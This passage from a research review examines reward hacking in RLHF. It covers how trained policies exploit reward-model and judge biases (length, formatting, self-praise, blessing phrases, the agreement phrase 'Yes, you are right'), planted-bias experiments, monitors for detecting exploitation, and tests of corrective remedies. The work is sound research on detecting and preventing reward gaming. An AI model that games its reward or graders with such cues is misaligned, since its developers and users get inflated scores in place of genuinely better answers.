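A developer could retrain the reward model repeatedly as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total drift into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. Doubling the number of rounds from four to eight would therefore add only as much as doubling it from one to two. The estimate, which they did not test, assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round.

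Overcorrection is the opposite risk, and the two-feature example shows how it would appear in a policy. Suppose the starting policy's answers vary in quality and length with a standard deviation of 1, normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3. PPO's ideal solution multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales. With $\tau$ set so that the KL divergence is 0.5 in every row, the average answer changes as follows:

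| Core weight | Length weight | Change in quality | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | +0.24 | +0.93 | +0.62 |
| 0.60 | 0 | +1.00 | +0.30 |
| 0.66 | −0.20 | +0.95 | 0.00 |
| 0.60 | −0.60 | +0.59 | −0.59 |

Training against the reward model that ignores length still makes answers longer, because better answers tend to be longer. A developer who aims for no change in length would end up with the third row, where the reward model penalizes length and some of the policy's drift goes toward avoiding thorough answers. In the fourth row, the policy has learned to give terse answers.

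The four newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalized verbose correct answers, so developers working with recent models may already have the problem in the second row.

### Planting a known bias

In an ordinary training run, a developer sees only the reward, and a rising reward could mean better answers or more exploitation. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two by planting the bias themselves. In rubric-based training, a language model judges each answer against a list of criteria, and its score is the reward. They used two judges. One scored the answer in the normal way, and the other checked only whether the answer contained a chosen feature. The policy's reward was

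$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise.

Wang and colleagues used Qwen3-4B as the policy and trained it with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. The four planted biases favored particular words, a particular format, blessing phrases and explicit self-praise. The researchers tried each bias on an instruction-following task and a health task, for eight runs in all.

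They dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which two measures had each passed a threshold: the gap between the biased and clean scores, and the share of high-scoring answers with the planted feature. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common starting step. The last column gives each policy's final score on a test of its own task. Training on the clean reward alone raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3 for instructions and from 42.8 to 47.4 for health.

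| Task | Planted bias | Early odds ratio | Exploitation starts at step | Final test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Instructions | Blessing phrases | – | Not exploited | – |
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
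| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| Health | Format | – | Not exploited | – |

In the six runs with exploitation, the biased score kept rising while the clean score leveled off or fell. All six policies did worse on their own task than the policy trained on the clean reward.

Someone using only a general benchmark could easily have missed this. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the self-praising policy from the instruction task scored 10.5 and the policy trained on the clean reward scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the language model favors answers with some of the same features.

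The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. When the feature was more common in successful answers, exploitation tended to start sooner, probably because training on the task reinforced both together. Six runs on one small model are weak evidence for a general rule. If the pattern does generalize, policies should start exploiting a length bias early, since length usually correlates with quality.

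Exploitation seems to spread faster when the policy can easily produce the feature. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the format in 66% of trials and each of the other five features in at least 95%. The format bias was the only one of the six that spread slowly once exploitation had started.

The two biases that the policy did not exploit earned the same reward bonus as the others, and the policy exploited each of them on the other task. Wang and colleagues suggest that the features were too rare in those settings for the policy to discover within the run. A cue that stays rare during a test may therefore still earn a large reward, and the policy might find it in a longer run or with different prompts.

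This design adds the bias directly to the reward, so it doesn't test any of the remedies described earlier. To test one, a developer could plant the bias in the preference labels instead, by adding the bonus to the clean scores and drawing labels from the totals. The developer would then train reward models with and without the remedy, and train a policy on each. Comparing the policies' clean scores would show whether the remedy had helped. These scores are only certain to be free of the planted bias, because the judge that produces them may have other biases.

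### A test protocol

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) criticizes many earlier remedies as one-shot repairs that don't monitor exploitation during later optimization. A test that would catch such exploitation needs the following:

1. **The same starting point.** Every run should use the same policy, prompts and training settings. The reward models should share a base model from the policy's own family, and the uncorrected one should get as many extra ordinary pairs as the remedy adds.
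2. **The same drift.** Results should be compared at equal KL divergence as well as at equal numbers of steps, so that slower learning doesn't pass for robustness. This works only within one optimization method, because Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL than best-of-N for a similar gain.
3. **PPO as well as best-of-N.** Best-of-N takes less compute and shows whether the reward model picks good answers from the starting policy. PPO also shows what happens when the policy can make rare answers common.
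4. **Measurements over the whole run.** Cue frequency and clean quality should be recorded at regular checkpoints, until well after clean quality has peaked in the uncorrected run.
5. **A clean measure of quality.** Known answers work for math, and unit tests work for code. For open questions, the judge should be a person or model that has shown little preference for the cue on rewritten pairs.
6. **Cues outside the correction.** If the remedy targets length, the test should also count lists, bold text, flattery, hedging and agreement with a mistaken user.
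7. **Several seeds.** On 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points before any variation between training runs.
8. **A simple length penalty.** The developer subtracts a fixed amount per word from the uncorrected reward and tries several amounts. Wang and colleagues used a baseline of this kind when they tested their MMD penalty with PPO.

Counting only the listed cues will miss exploits nobody expected. In the planted-bias study, a language-model agent searched the training logs for changes over time without seeing the clean scores. It detected exploitation in all six runs, while monitors that examined each step separately missed it in three. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) track the share of answers whose internal representations lie unusually far from those of the starting policy's answers. Unusual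 answers aren't necessarily bad, but a rising share is a reason to read the answers.

The right cue frequency is rarely zero. The developer can estimate it by running best-of-N with the clean judge and counting the cue in the answers it picks. A remedy succeeds if clean quality is higher than with both the uncorrected reward and the best length penalty at the same drift, and later declines less or not at all. The cue should stay near the clean judge's level, and no other cue should rise to replace it. The result should hold with PPO and in nearly every seed. Other patterns suggest particular failures:

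| Targeted cue | Clean quality | Other cues | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the clean judge's level | No better than uncorrected | More common | The policy has switched cues |
| Well below the clean judge's level | No better, or worse | Any change | The remedy overcorrects |
| Less common at equal steps, unchanged at equal drift | Unchanged at equal drift | Unchanged | The policy has only learned more slowly |
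| Near the clean judge's level | Same as with the length penalty | Unchanged | The length penalty would have been enough |
| Rare in every run, including the uncorrected one | Unchanged | Unchanged | The policy never found the cue, so the test is uninformative |

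## What policies did when trained against corrected reward models

Best-of-N puts the least optimization pressure on a reward model, DPO on a fixed batch of answers usually puts more, and PPO puts the most. A correction that works under best-of-N may therefore fail under PPO, so the results below go from least pressure to most.

### How the studies score a policy

Several of these studies use AlpacaEval, in which a language model, usually GPT-4, compares the policy's answers to 805 prompts with reference answers. The *raw win rate* is the share of comparisons the policy wins. Because the judge tends to favor longer answers, AlpacaEval also gives a *length-controlled win rate*. It fits a regression of the form

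$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\big(a + b\,g(\Delta) + c_x\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $g$ levels off for large differences, and $c_x$ allows for the difficulty of the prompt. Setting $\Delta$ to zero and averaging the predictions gives the length-controlled rate.

Like length balancing, this adjustment discounts useful content that comes with length, so it can give a policy with short answers too much credit. The raw rate gives long answers too much credit when the judge favors length for its own sake. It is safer to look at both rates together with the average length.

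### Best-of-N

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* compares Crome with other reward models on all 2,985 RewardBench prompts. Gemma-2-9B-IT generated N answers to each prompt, Crome and a rival reward model each picked one, and GPT-4 compared the two picks.

| N | Crome wins / ordinary model wins / tie | Crome's share of decided comparisons | Crome wins / RRM wins / tie | Crome's share of decided comparisons |
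|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1% / 13.9% / 58.1% | 67% | 28.0% / 14.1% / 57.8% | 66% |
| 8 | 34.3% / 17.2% / 48.4% | 67% | 34.4% / 17.2% / 48.5% | 67% |
| 16 | 39.9% / 20.5% / 39.5% | 66% | 41.1% / 20.4% / 38.5% | 67% |
| 32 | 44.8% / 21.9% / 33.3% | 67% | 45.5% / 22.0% / 32.5% | 67% |

Crome won about two-thirds of the decided comparisons at every N. Its lead widened at large N only because ties became less common, presumably because two reward models seldom pick the same answer out of 32. The paper instead takes the gains at large N as evidence that Crome handles rare cues, which turn up more often among many samples. But if rare cues had caused more errors in the other models at large N, Crome's share of the decided comparisons should have risen.

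Crome beat RRM and the ordinary model by almost the same margin. If GPT-4's verdicts are roughly transitive, RRM's picks were no better than the ordinary model's, although RRM scored slightly higher on RewardBench.

Two further tests measured correctness and safety instead of general preference. On GSM8K, where the answers are known, Crome picked correct responses more often than the other two models did. On WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless requests, it picked fewer responses that complied with harmful requests than the other models did, and the difference grew with N. Crome picked refusals to harmless requests about as often as the others did, so the safety gain did not come from refusing everything.

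For RRM, Liu and colleagues used the same policy and took GPT-4's answers to the AlpacaEval prompts as the reference. MT-Bench, in the last column, is a set of two-turn conversations that a language model grades from 1 to 10.

| Reward model and optimizer | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average characters | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, best of 8 | 36.9% | 50.1% | 3,072 | – |
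| RRM, best of 8 | 47.7% | 53.2% | 1,770 | – |
| Ordinary, best of 64 | 40.5% | 57.6% | 2,992 | – |
| RRM, best of 64 | 62.8% | 63.0% | 1,770 | – |
| Ordinary, DPO | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 | 7.27 |
| ODIN, DPO | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 | 8.39 |
| RRM, DPO | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 | 8.31 |
| RRM without ties, DPO | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 | 8.44 |

RRM's picks were over 40% shorter than the ordinary model's but won slightly more often. Going from 8 to 64 samples raised RRM's raw win rate by 9.8 points, compared with 7.5 for the ordinary model. A reward model with fewer exploitable errors should show this pattern.

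The length-controlled gains are much larger, at 11 points for best-of-8 and 22 for best-of-64, but they are hard to interpret. RRM's answers have nearly the same average length in all three settings, from 1,723 to 1,770 characters. Yet the length adjustment lowers RRM's win rate by 5.5 points for best-of-8, hardly changes it for best-of-64, and raises it by 9.2 points for DPO. AlpacaEval fits the length effect separately for each policy, so the adjustment can differ in this way, and a large length-controlled gain may reflect the fit as much as the answers.

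Liu and colleagues also tested a planted cue. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred answers in the reward models' training data. They then added the phrase to between 5% and 50% of the policy's sampled answers and counted how often best-of-N picked an answer that had it. At a rate of 5%, a reward model that ignores the phrase would pick an answer with it for about 5% of prompts. A reward model that always ranked answers with the phrase highest would pick one for 34% of prompts at N = 8 and 96% at N = 64. RRM picked answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did. However, this cue depends only on the answer, and RRM's construction balances cues of that kind.

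### DPO on one batch of answers

For the DPO rows in the table, Gemma-2-9B-IT generated five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, then trained on the best and worst of each five for up to two epochs, without generating new answers during training.

The main result is that the length-controlled win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. The raw win rate rose by only 2.2 points, about one standard error with 805 prompts, so GPT-4 judged the two policies about equally good even though RRM's answers were 29% shorter. This is still useful because GPT-4 often favors longer answers.

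It is less clear that RRM's broader approach was necessary. ODIN corrects only for length, and its policy scored slightly higher than RRM's on MT-Bench but had a lower win rate on AlpacaEval. The ties in RRM's training data made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues give no score for Gemma-2-9B-IT before DPO, so the comparison doesn't show whether training against RRM improved the policy or only avoided the harm done by the ordinary reward model.

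Zhao and colleagues tested FiMi-RM under best-of-N and a still milder form of DPO. They took 8,000 existing preference pairs and replaced the human labels with labels from each reward model, so the policies trained on the same answers and only the labels differed. GPT-4 compared the trained policies' answers with those of the shared starting policy. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate, the raw win rate and the average number of tokens.

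| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B, best of 8 | Gemma2-9B, best of 8 | Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | Gemma2-9B, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.3% / 73.8% / 148 | 62.9% / 65.8% / 179 | 58.6% / 61.7% / 254 | 57.4% / 59.8% / 267 |
| Fixed length penalty | 69.2% / 74.5% / 144 | 62.7% / 65.6% / 158 | 57.7% / 62.9% / 227 | 57.8% / 60.0% / 250 |
| ODIN | 71.4% / 75.6% / 115 | 63.5% / 65.2% / 168 | 58.9% / 63.2% / 244 | 58.0% / 61.2% / 214 |
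| FiMi-RM | 72.6% / 76.4% / 125 | 66.7% / 67.8% / 123 | 62.2% / 67.3% / 174 | 59.5% / 61.6% / 189 |

FiMi-RM has the best win rates in every column, but most of its gains are small. If we treat the two policies' win rates as independent, only its 5.6-point raw gain for Qwen under DPO is larger than two standard errors. Its answers are also shorter than those from the fixed length penalty in every column. A stronger penalty might have closed part of the gap, so a fair comparison would match the two methods on length.

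Zhao and colleagues also ran IFEval, which uses code to check whether answers follow instructions such as a required format, so the judge's preferences can't affect the score. Policies trained against FiMi-RM followed all the instructions in 19.0% of prompts with Qwen and 19.6% with Gemma, compared with 17.4% and 18.0% for policies trained against the ordinary reward model. Both gains are 1.6 points, which is about the standard error of a single score on this test, so they are encouraging but weak evidence of improvement.

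All of these DPO results come from one round of training on a fixed set of answers. The formatting bias that Zhang and colleagues planted grew faster when the policy kept generating new answers for the reward model to score, so a single offline round probably understates how much a policy could exploit the bias that remains in a corrected reward model. Zhao and colleagues left out PPO because it needs more computation and is sensitive to its settings.

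### PPO and length

The earliest of these PPO tests gave different results on different datasets. Singhal and colleagues trained Llama-7B policies against reward models fitted to length-balanced data. On 500 prompts from each dataset, twelve simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models compared these policies' answers with those of a policy trained on the uncorrected reward.

| Dataset | Average tokens: start / uncorrected / balanced | Balanced policy's win rate against uncorrected | Share of the uncorrected policy's reward gain left at equal length |
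|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 203 / 257 / 148 | 57% | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 / 94 / 82 | 44% | 27% |
| WebGPT | 100 / 230 / – | – | 2% |

The last column helps explain the pattern. Singhal and colleagues grouped answers into 20-token ranges and compared rewards within each range before and after ordinary PPO. On WebGPT, nearly all of the reward gain came from writing longer answers. On Stack Exchange, about half of the gain remained among answers of similar length, so the reward model had learned something else that PPO could improve when longer answers no longer earned more reward. They report no policy results for balancing on WebGPT, where the balanced reward model was barely more accurate than guessing.

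They also tried a forerunner of RRM, in which a rejected answer to the prompt is ranked above a preferred answer to a different prompt. It won 58% of comparisons on Stack Exchange, 49% on WebGPT and 44% on RLCD. On Stack Exchange, its answers were as long as those from ordinary PPO (256 tokens), so the improvement there did not come from shorter answers.

A policy can win more often than its starting point even if its reward doesn't measure quality. In one control, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Policies trained on this formula beat the starting policy 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack Exchange and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained on learned reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. Picking the longest of eight samples won only 48%, 57% and 52%, so the judges weren't simply preferring longer answers. The researchers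 suggest that the KL penalty steers PPO away from repetitive padding and towards more descriptive answers.

Kim and colleagues report a much larger PPO gain from their counterfactual pairs. They start all their policies from the same fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B and compare them with Llama-2-7B-chat on AlpacaEval.

| Policy | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
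| Starting policy | 17.0% | 25.7% | 2,061 |
| PPO, original reward model | 19.0% | 28.5% | 2,048 |
| PPO, ODIN | 12.2% | 11.3% | 1,026 |
| PPO, original reward model fine-tuned on the new pairs | 37.2% | 32.6% | 1,118 |
| PPO, base model trained on the new pairs | 36.1% | 30.7% | 1,072 |

The length-controlled rate nearly doubled, while the raw rate rose by about four points. Unusually, PPO with the original reward model did not lengthen the answers. The baseline policy was therefore not exploiting length, so the experiment doesn't show whether the new pairs would prevent a policy from doing so.

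Training against the corrected reward cut the length of answers almost in half. Shortness alone doesn't explain the gain, because ODIN's policy wrote equally short answers and did much worse. But the corrected reward model scored barely above chance on RewardBench, so it seems unlikely to have taught the policy much about content. The small starting policy may have padded its answers or repeated itself, and the corrected reward model may have led PPO to remove the worthless text. If so, a simple length penalty might have worked as well, but Kim and colleagues did not train a policy with one.

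Wang and colleagues trained many Llama-3 8B policies with PPO, varying the PPO settings and the strength of their MMD penalty, and plotted each policy's length and its win rate over the starting policy. Both versions of the penalty gave a better trade-off between win rate and length than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. This design is good because it compares the remedies across a range of lengths instead of at one arbitrary setting.

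The plot's scale exaggerates the differences, though, because the score is 50 plus the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. A policy that wins 60% of comparisons and loses 40% scores 70. Without ties, a ten-point gap on the plot is a five-point gap in the ordinary win rate.

### PPO and other cues

The same study contains the most direct count of an agreement phrase in trained policies. Wang and colleagues ran PPO against the reward models trained on data with the planted phrase "Yes, you are right." They then sampled 50 answers to each test prompt and counted the prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase. Averaged over three runs, the share was 92.7% with the ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the overall MMD penalty and 19.8% with the conditional (within-label) penalty.

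These figures count only prompts where all 50 answers contain the phrase, so it is hard to tell from them how often a policy uses it. If every answer had the same independent chance of containing the phrase, that chance would be 99.8% for the policy at 92.7% and 96.8% for the policy at 19.8%. The best policy could therefore still use the phrase in nearly every answer. At the other extreme, it could use the phrase in every answer to a fifth of the prompts and in no answers to the rest. The average share of answers containing the phrase would distinguish these cases.

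In every prompt in this test, the user suggests the correct answer but expresses doubt, so "Yes, you are right" is an accurate reply. The experiment shows that the penalty reduces the policy's use of a stock phrase, but not that the policy would contradict a user who is wrong.

Wang and colleagues' sentiment tests are more informative because the right answers are known. They altered sets of reviews so that every positive one mentioned a particular concept, such as food, and trained policies to label reviews as positive or negative. The table averages results over three concepts per dataset. Accuracy covers only reviews that mention the concept, and bias is how much the policy's labels shift when the concept is present.

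| Reviews | Accuracy: ordinary / overall penalty / within-label penalty | Bias: ordinary / overall penalty / within-label penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1% / 97.7% / 98.6% | 13.9 / 3.8 / 0.6 |
| IMDB | 73.9% / 88.0% / 57.6% | 18.2 / 11.7 / 6.2 |
| Amazon shoes | 67.0% / 65.3% / 82.4% | 9.9 / 2.3 / 1.8 |

On Yelp, both penalties removed most of the bias and made the policy far more accurate. On IMDB, the within-label penalty gave the lowest bias but reduced accuracy to 57.6% on a two-way choice. A policy that guesses at random also has no bias towards a concept, so a study that measured only bias would have ranked this penalty first. The better penalty also differed between the datasets, so it is risky to choose one without a separate measure of quality.

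In another experiment, the cue was a person's demographic group. On questions that only imply gender, race or age, these attributes had an average effect of 0.334 on the starting policy's decisions. PPO reduced this to 0.224 with the ordinary reward model, 0.158 with the within-label penalty and 0.107 with the overall penalty. In GPT-4o's comparisons, the quality of general answers changed little.

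Yang and colleagues also tested CausalRM by using PPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems and a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on Anthropic's dialogue data. They report consistent improvements over their baselines, which include an ordinary reward model. The math results are stronger evidence because those problems have known answers.

### When a correction changes the direction of drift

*Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) followed policies for long enough to see gains disappear. The reward came from a critic, a network trained to predict whether a solution to a math problem will turn out to be correct. The critic is not a preference-trained reward model, but it has a similar flaw. Among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, its score falls as length increases, with a correlation of −0.43.

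In an early run with the raw score as the reward, Qwen3-4B shortened its answers by 73% within 100 steps. Its accuracy on held-out problems fell by 17 points, while the reward rose further and further above the policy's true success rate.

Li and colleagues then subtracted a correction for length, which they estimated separately for correct and incorrect answers so that it would not remove the difference between them. They ran PPO with four versions of the correction. They measured each version's strength as the spread of the correction among answers to the same problem, divided by the score gap between correct and incorrect answers. The accuracy figures are for AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition problems on which the starting policy scored 21.2%.

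| Strength of correction | Change in answer length | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −35.2% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | −4.2% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | +12.8% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | +33.6% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

The policy shortened its answers when trained without a correction and lengthened them when trained with the strongest correction. A developer looking only at length would choose something near the 16% version, which kept length almost constant but ended only about one point above the starting policy. The policy trained with the strongest correction peaked highest and then fell furthest, so stopping early or reporting only the best checkpoint would have made that correction look clearly best.

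Each correction strength had one run, and the runs stopped after anywhere from 87 to 257 steps. With 30 problems, accuracy differences of a few points may be noise. The change in length is much larger and closely follows the strength of the correction.

The policy with the strongest correction also restated its own answer more and more, from an average of 1.8 times per response at first to 67.9 by the end. As accuracy fell, it correlated more strongly with restatement (−0.87) than with length (−0.51). Li and colleagues' correction had no term for restatement, so detecting it required reading the answers or counting the repetitions.

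To address this, they converted the corrected score into a yes-or-no reward, so raising an answer's score beyond the threshold earned nothing more. In three runs of over 300 steps, length stayed within 13% of its starting value, and accuracy on AIME ended at an average of 21.2%, compared with 21.7% for PPO trained on the true outcomes. Some drift remained. The share of answers that passed the threshold initially exceeded the share that were correct by 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points, and by step 300 the gap had grown to about five points.

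A yes-or-no reward suits math, where answers are right or wrong. For open questions, it would discard most of the information about which acceptable answer is better. A developer could still limit the reward for very high scores, but this experiment doesn't test that.

### The policy tests side by side

Each row compares a remedy with the uncorrected reward. For studies with several settings, the table gives the one with the strongest optimization or the most informative measurement.

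| Remedy and study | Policy and optimizer | Judge or test | Result: uncorrected → corrected | Cue use in the chosen or trained answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crome, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* | Gemma-2-9B-IT, best of 32 | GPT-4 | Crome wins 44.8%, loses 21.9% | No cue count with the win rates |
| RRM, Liu and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B-IT, best of 64 | GPT-4 | Raw 57.6% → 63.0%; length-controlled 40.5% → 62.8% | 2,992 → 1,770 characters; planted phrase less common |
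| RRM, Liu and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B-IT, DPO | GPT-4 | Raw 41.1% → 43.3%; length-controlled 33.5% → 52.5% | 2,416 → 1,723 characters |
| FiMi-RM, Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | GPT-4 | Raw 61.7% → 67.3%; length-controlled 58.6% → 62.2% | 254 → 174 tokens |
| Length balancing, Singhal and colleagues | Llama-7B, PPO | Simulated annotators | Wins 57% on Stack Exchange, 44% on RLCD | 257 → 148 and 94 → 82 tokens |
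| Counterfactual pairs, Kim and colleagues | OpenLLaMA-3B, PPO | AlpacaEval | Raw 28.5% → 32.6%; length-controlled 19.0% → 37.2% | 2,048 → 1,118 characters |
| Within-label MMD penalty, Wang and colleagues | Llama-3 8B, PPO | Known sentiment labels | Accuracy up on Yelp and Amazon, down on IMDB | Bias down on all three |
| CausalRM, Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B and its math version, PPO | Math and dialogue tests | Reported gains on both tasks | Length and a stock phrase, tested in the reward model |
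| Strongest length correction, Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, PPO | Known math answers | Final accuracy 17.1% → 16.2%; peak 23.8% → 29.2% | Length change −35% → +34% |

In the four rows with both raw and length-controlled win rates, answers became 29% to 45% shorter, raw win rates rose by 2 to 6 points, and length-controlled win rates rose by 4 to 22 points. The remedies therefore consistently produced shorter answers that judges liked at least as much, but how much they improved quality is much less certain.

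The judges may also share biases that the remedies did not correct. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 usually preferred the version of an answer with bold text, but the main AlpacaEval results in these studies report only the answers' length, not their formatting. A policy that wrote less and formatted more could raise its win rate without giving better answers. Researchers could easily check for this by counting bold text and lists in the answers they already have.

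Wang and colleagues' phrase count is the closest thing to a test of sycophancy in a policy, but the user was always right in it, so it can't show whether a policy would correct a user's mistake. The win rates don't show this either. This gap matters most for RRM, because its construction treats agreement with the user as part of an answer's relevance.

Some remedies have had no comparable test. Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained no policy against their patterned reward models. Moya and colleagues used ties to train language models directly with DPO, on hotel choices and planted emojis, so their results don't show how a policy behaves when trained against a reward model corrected with ties. Crome was tested by selecting answers, and FiMi-RM by selecting answers and by one epoch of DPO. For both, the next test should be a long PPO run scored on known answers, with a well-tuned length penalty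 as the baseline.
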